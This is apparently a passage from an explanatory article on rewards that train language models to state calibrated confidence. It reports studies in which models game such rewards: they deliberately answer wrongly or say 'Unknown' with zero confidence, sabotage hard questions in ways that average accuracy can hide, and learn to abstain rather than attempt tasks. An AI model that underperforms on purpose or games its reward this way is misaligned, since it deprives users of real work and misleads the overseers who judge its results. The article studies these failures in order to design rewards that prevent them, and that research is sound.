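Other groups have found that RLCR lowers accuracy more than these results suggest. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths. Its accuracy on maths tests was 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with a correctness reward. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses, of two to three percentage points, in maths and code. These losses are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the policy with the highest reward, not how quickly training reaches it. The p² reward also gives only a small increase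 for improving the model's weakest answers. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% increases the expected reward by 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under a plain correctness reward, though nobody has shown that this causes the losses.

Lee and Lee also ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning. They penalize the model when this confidence is high and the answer is wrong, or when the answer is right but the two confidences differ. This recovered more than half of the accuracy the Llama model had lost, bringing its accuracy to 56.7%.

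### Which rewards can't be gamed?

RLCR pays the same bonus for every right answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the conditions for a more general reward, where the payment for a right answer, f(c), and for a wrong one, g(c), can depend on the stated confidence c in any smooth way. Honest confidence and the best available answer are together an optimal choice exactly when three conditions hold:

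1. c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 for every c.
2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As c approaches zero, f is at least as large as g.

The first two conditions make the reward proper. The first is the balance between gains and losses that made the rain forecaster stop at 70%. The third prevents sabotage. When confidence is honest, the expected reward rises at a rate of f(c) − g(c) as the answer improves. The second condition makes this difference smallest near c = 0, so it is never negative as long as it isn't negative there. RLCR only just meets the third condition, since f and g are both 0 at c = 0. If f is strictly increasing and g strictly decreasing, the only optimal choice is to report honest confidence and give the best answer.

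Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the examiner announces. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer scores −3. A model with a 40% chance of being right would score −1.4 on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one with an 80% chance would score 0.2 on average. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above t.

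Now suppose the model states a confidence c and a program enters it in many such quizzes at once, submitting its answer where the threshold is below c and abstaining in the rest. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these come to 2c − c² and −c², which is the RLCR reward. The factor 1 − t appears because Kalai's quiz always gives 1 for a right answer. Without that convention, the weights are even, as in the stack of coupons. A deliberately wrong answer can't score higher than abstaining in any of the quizzes, so it can't score higher in their weighted sum. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their three conditions is a weighted sum of quizzes like this, plus a constant for each result, which must be at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones.

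### What happened when models could game the reward

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, with a range of rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, they divided the test questions by difficulty:

| Reward | Sabotage pays below | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
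| Brier plus 1 if right | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Twice Brier plus 1 if right | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic plus 1 if right | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results closely match the theory. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which suggests that it selectively gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Near the end of training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

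Tan and colleagues warn that a developer who watches only overall accuracy could miss selective sabotage, because accuracy on easy questions may keep improving and raise the average.

A reward that can be gamed doesn't always lead to gaming. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled Brier and logarithmic rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. But on another maths dataset, BigMath, accuracy on the hard questions was 27.5% with the logarithmic reward and 32.3% with the correctness reward, although most of those questions were well within the range where giving up earns a higher reward. Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic version on HotpotQA, where accuracy was only slightly lower, at 59.5%, and did not collapse.

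A sound reward doesn't guarantee good results either. One of the rewards that met all three conditions gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. On the easier DeepMath problems, the model trained with it was right only 33% of the time, compared with 53% for the model trained with the correctness reward. The conditions rule out an incentive to sabotage, so the lower accuracy must have another cause, possibly the reward's unlimited penalty for confident mistakes.

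A trainer can still use the logarithmic score safely by scaling it down. If confidence can't go below 1/203, or about 0.5%, a right answer can score at most ln 202, or about 5.3, less than a wrong one. If the score is divided by 5.3, a bonus of 1 is enough. This version showed no signs of gaming in tests by Tan and colleagues.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Some trainers set a single threshold and don't ask the model for a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with RLCR, but when they asked it for a confidence, its ECE was 0.31, because the reward had trained it only to judge whether its chance of being right was above 50%. If the model instead gives a calibrated confidence, the user can choose a threshold later. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit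 Confidence Targets*, a 2026 paper, uses RLCR this way for comparison, replacing an answer with an abstention whenever the stated confidence is below the chosen target.

A reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies models that choose between a sure reward b and an attempt that earns a reward r only if it succeeds. If attempts succeed with probability p, GRPO initially favours attempts when pr is greater than b and the sure reward when pr is smaller. One model in the paper got 70.1% of grade-school maths problems right when it answered. If the reward for a right answer is 1, any reward above 0.701 for "I don't know" therefore pushes this model towards abstaining.

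Abstaining might be the best choice given the model's current ability, but a model that stops trying also stops improving. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a race between learning to abstain and getting better at the task. In their logic tasks, some models that started slightly below the break-even point recovered, because their success rate rose soon enough to keep them making attempts. When the researchers instead rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, models below the break-even point always collapsed. No model that started above that point had collapsed by the end in any of their seven set-ups, including the maths one. They suggest rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved.

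This may also help explain why gaming is erratic. Under these rewards, a wrong answer with 0% confidence always earns 0, and a weak or overconfident model's honest attempts can average below 0. Whether the model learns to give such answers depends on whether it happens to try one while its honest attempts are still scoring badly. A trainer could reduce the risk by training for accuracy first, but that isn't enough if the later training doesn't reward accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained the whole output of a model with 63% accuracy on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

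### Leaving the answer untrained

A different solution is to reward confidence without letting that reward shape the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already generated. The reward depends on the answer, but the training changes only the words that follow it, so it doesn't reinforce sabotage. Those words cannot influence whether the answer is correct, so the trainer needs no bonus.

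Damani and colleagues tested a version of this, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, so restricting the update prevented the collapse. But the confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a right answer ranked above a wrong one only 53% of the time. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for accuracy may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer improve each other.

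A later comparison is more favourable to the two-stage approach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that on maths, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.145 and the *Rewarding Doubt* model 0.169. On general questions outside the training data, the RLCR model had the higher ECE, at 0.312 compared with 0.240. The two models' accuracy was almost the same.

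A third method, DCPO, trains the answer and the confidence together but rewards them separately. According to Fan and colleagues, the answer's reward depends on whether it is correct, while the confidence's reward compares the confidence with a target. That target mixes the answer's correctness with the model's success rate over several attempts at the question. If the success rate is 60% and correctness and success rate have equal weight, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one.

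DCPO's reward uses the absolute gap between confidence and target, so it has the same problem as the linear score. If the model can't tell whether its answer is right, the target is 80% with probability 0.6 and 30% with probability 0.4. A squared penalty would make the average target, 60%, the best report. The absolute gap instead favors 80%, because that is the more likely target. Separating the rewards removes the incentive to sabotage the answer, but the trainer still needs a proper rule for the confidence.

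Another approach keeps a single reward but penalizes every wrong answer. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from retrieved documents, gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 or less, so lowering confidence can reduce the penalty but not eliminate it. Abstentions earn a separate reward based on how reliable the model's other answers to the same question were.

### When confidence sticks at a few values

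Even if a reward has the right optimum, the model may rarely try the confidence it should report. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes three open-weight models that, before training, gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Their confidence peaked at similar values for right and wrong answers. RLCR training improved calibration, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. After training, its confidence mostly moved between a few frequently used values. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one maths test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

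The policy gradient explains why. If the model gives confidence i with probability πᵢ, the push towards that confidence is

πᵢ × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right, and the model gives a confidence of 90% in 99% of rollouts and 60% in the rest. Under the Brier score, answering 60% earns 0.09 more on average than answering 90%, but because the model rarely answers 60%, the push towards that answer is only about 0.0009. If the model gave the two numbers equally often, the push would be 25 times as large.

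The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 answers to each training question and replaces each stated confidence with the equal mixture of success rate and correctness described above. It then fine-tunes the model on examples selected so that every confidence value is equally common, but trains it to imitate only the reasoning that led to right answers. Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, with slightly higher accuracy.

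The paper proves that the mixed target leaves the honest confidence optimal under a proper rule. The proof doesn't quite cover the fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the words of the target. In the 60% example, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to write "80%" some of the time and "30%" the rest, not "60%". This variation still gives the later reinforcement learning several numbers to compare, which is what CalibSFT is for.

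CREDO, a method by Fan and colleagues, computes the model's confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model sample a number. Two reserved tokens stand for high and low confidence, and the model's confidence is the relative probability of the high-confidence token at the end of each answer. Because the network computes this value directly, the trainer can differentiate the Brier loss, as it can for a forecasting network that outputs a probability.

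This also removes a small penalty for randomness in the written number. If a model should say 60% but writes "50%" half the time and "70%" the other half, the randomness adds 0.01 to its expected Brier loss even though its average is right. The number of thresholds available is more important for users. RLCR's stated confidences gave them 15 usable thresholds in maths and 12 in code, while CREDO's gave 372 and 932. When Fan and colleagues replaced the older methods' written numbers with an average over the digits the model might have written, the ranking of answers improved but the calibration mostly didn't, so the training method matters as well as how the program reads the confidence.

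Researchers disagree about how much the Brier reward contributes once they add other signals. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplements it with rewards for how many questions a model can answer within a given error tolerance, which requires comparing confidences across questions. Removing the Brier reward made little difference, and sometimes helped.

### Several answers at once

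A model has no influence over the event if it is given a multiple-choice question and must assign a probability to every option. The event is then which option is right, and that was settled before the model saw the question. The ordinary multi-outcome Brier score rewards honesty here without any bonus, and sabotage is impossible because the model doesn't choose which answers to assess. For an open question, the program can't list every possible answer, so the model has to choose which ones to assess.

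Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss over the three. An answer with a chance p of being right therefore contributes

p − p(1 − p)/3

if its confidence is honest. This always rises with p, and more steeply at the low end than RLCR's p², so the incentive to find good answers is stronger.

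On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, sets of three answers contained 0.77 right answers on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a single-answer RLCR model. Confidence in the first answer was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but that answer was right less often (43% compared with 55%). In coding, accuracy on the first answer rose from 27% to 48%, but the model remained badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.37.

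On the hard version of HotpotQA, training the model to give several answers made calibration worse. The ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A calibrated model would have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. The reward favoured this, but Puri and colleagues report that training didn't explore enough for the model to learn it.

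### From its own answers to outside events

A model can also game a forecast of an outside event if it chooses what to forecast. Damani and colleagues built a small example where a program draws numbers from a hidden distribution over five options. The model sees up to five earlier draws, then names the option it expects next and states its confidence. It can't influence the draw, but it can make its guess wrong by naming an option that doesn't exist. When the reward was the logarithmic score plus 1, the model learned to name option −1 with 0% confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. When the reward was the Brier score plus 1, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

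The wording of a forecasting question therefore matters. "Will the incumbent win?" fixes the event in advance. If the question is "Who will win, and how sure are you?", the model can name somebody who isn't running and score well by reporting zero confidence. To prevent this, the scoring can add a bonus for being right, or the question can ask for a probability for every candidate.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier calibration training covered single answers, not whether an agent would eventually complete a long task. An agent that states its confidence at the start of a long task has more time afterwards to influence the outcome. Under the Brier score alone, an agent that has said 30% scores higher by failing than by succeeding. With RLCR's correctness bonus, success always scores at least as high as failure, but the difference is only 2c, where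 c is the stated confidence, so an agent that has said 5% gains only 0.10 by succeeding.

It is less clear whether a model that learns to judge its own answers also becomes better at forecasting elections or rainfall. Damani and colleagues tested transfer on trivia, science, common-sense and maths questions, not on outside events. Even there the transfer was partial, with an ECE of 0.21 on new datasets compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. Fan and colleagues tested RLCR models on code and found an ECE of 0.075 for one trained on code and 0.228 for one trained on maths. Apparent transfer can also be luck. Damani and colleagues' model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it was nearly always about 90% confident and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

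Some of what a model learns from judging its own answers should help it forecast. Both tasks require it to avoid confident claims when it lacks evidence, which was also much of what AlphaBet's model learned from real events. But a model can often judge its own answer from clues in its reasoning, such as a missing paragraph or a step that didn't work. Those clues are little help in estimating how often incumbents lose or how fast a ceasefire tends to break down, and a model that has only judged its own answers has had no practice making such estimates.
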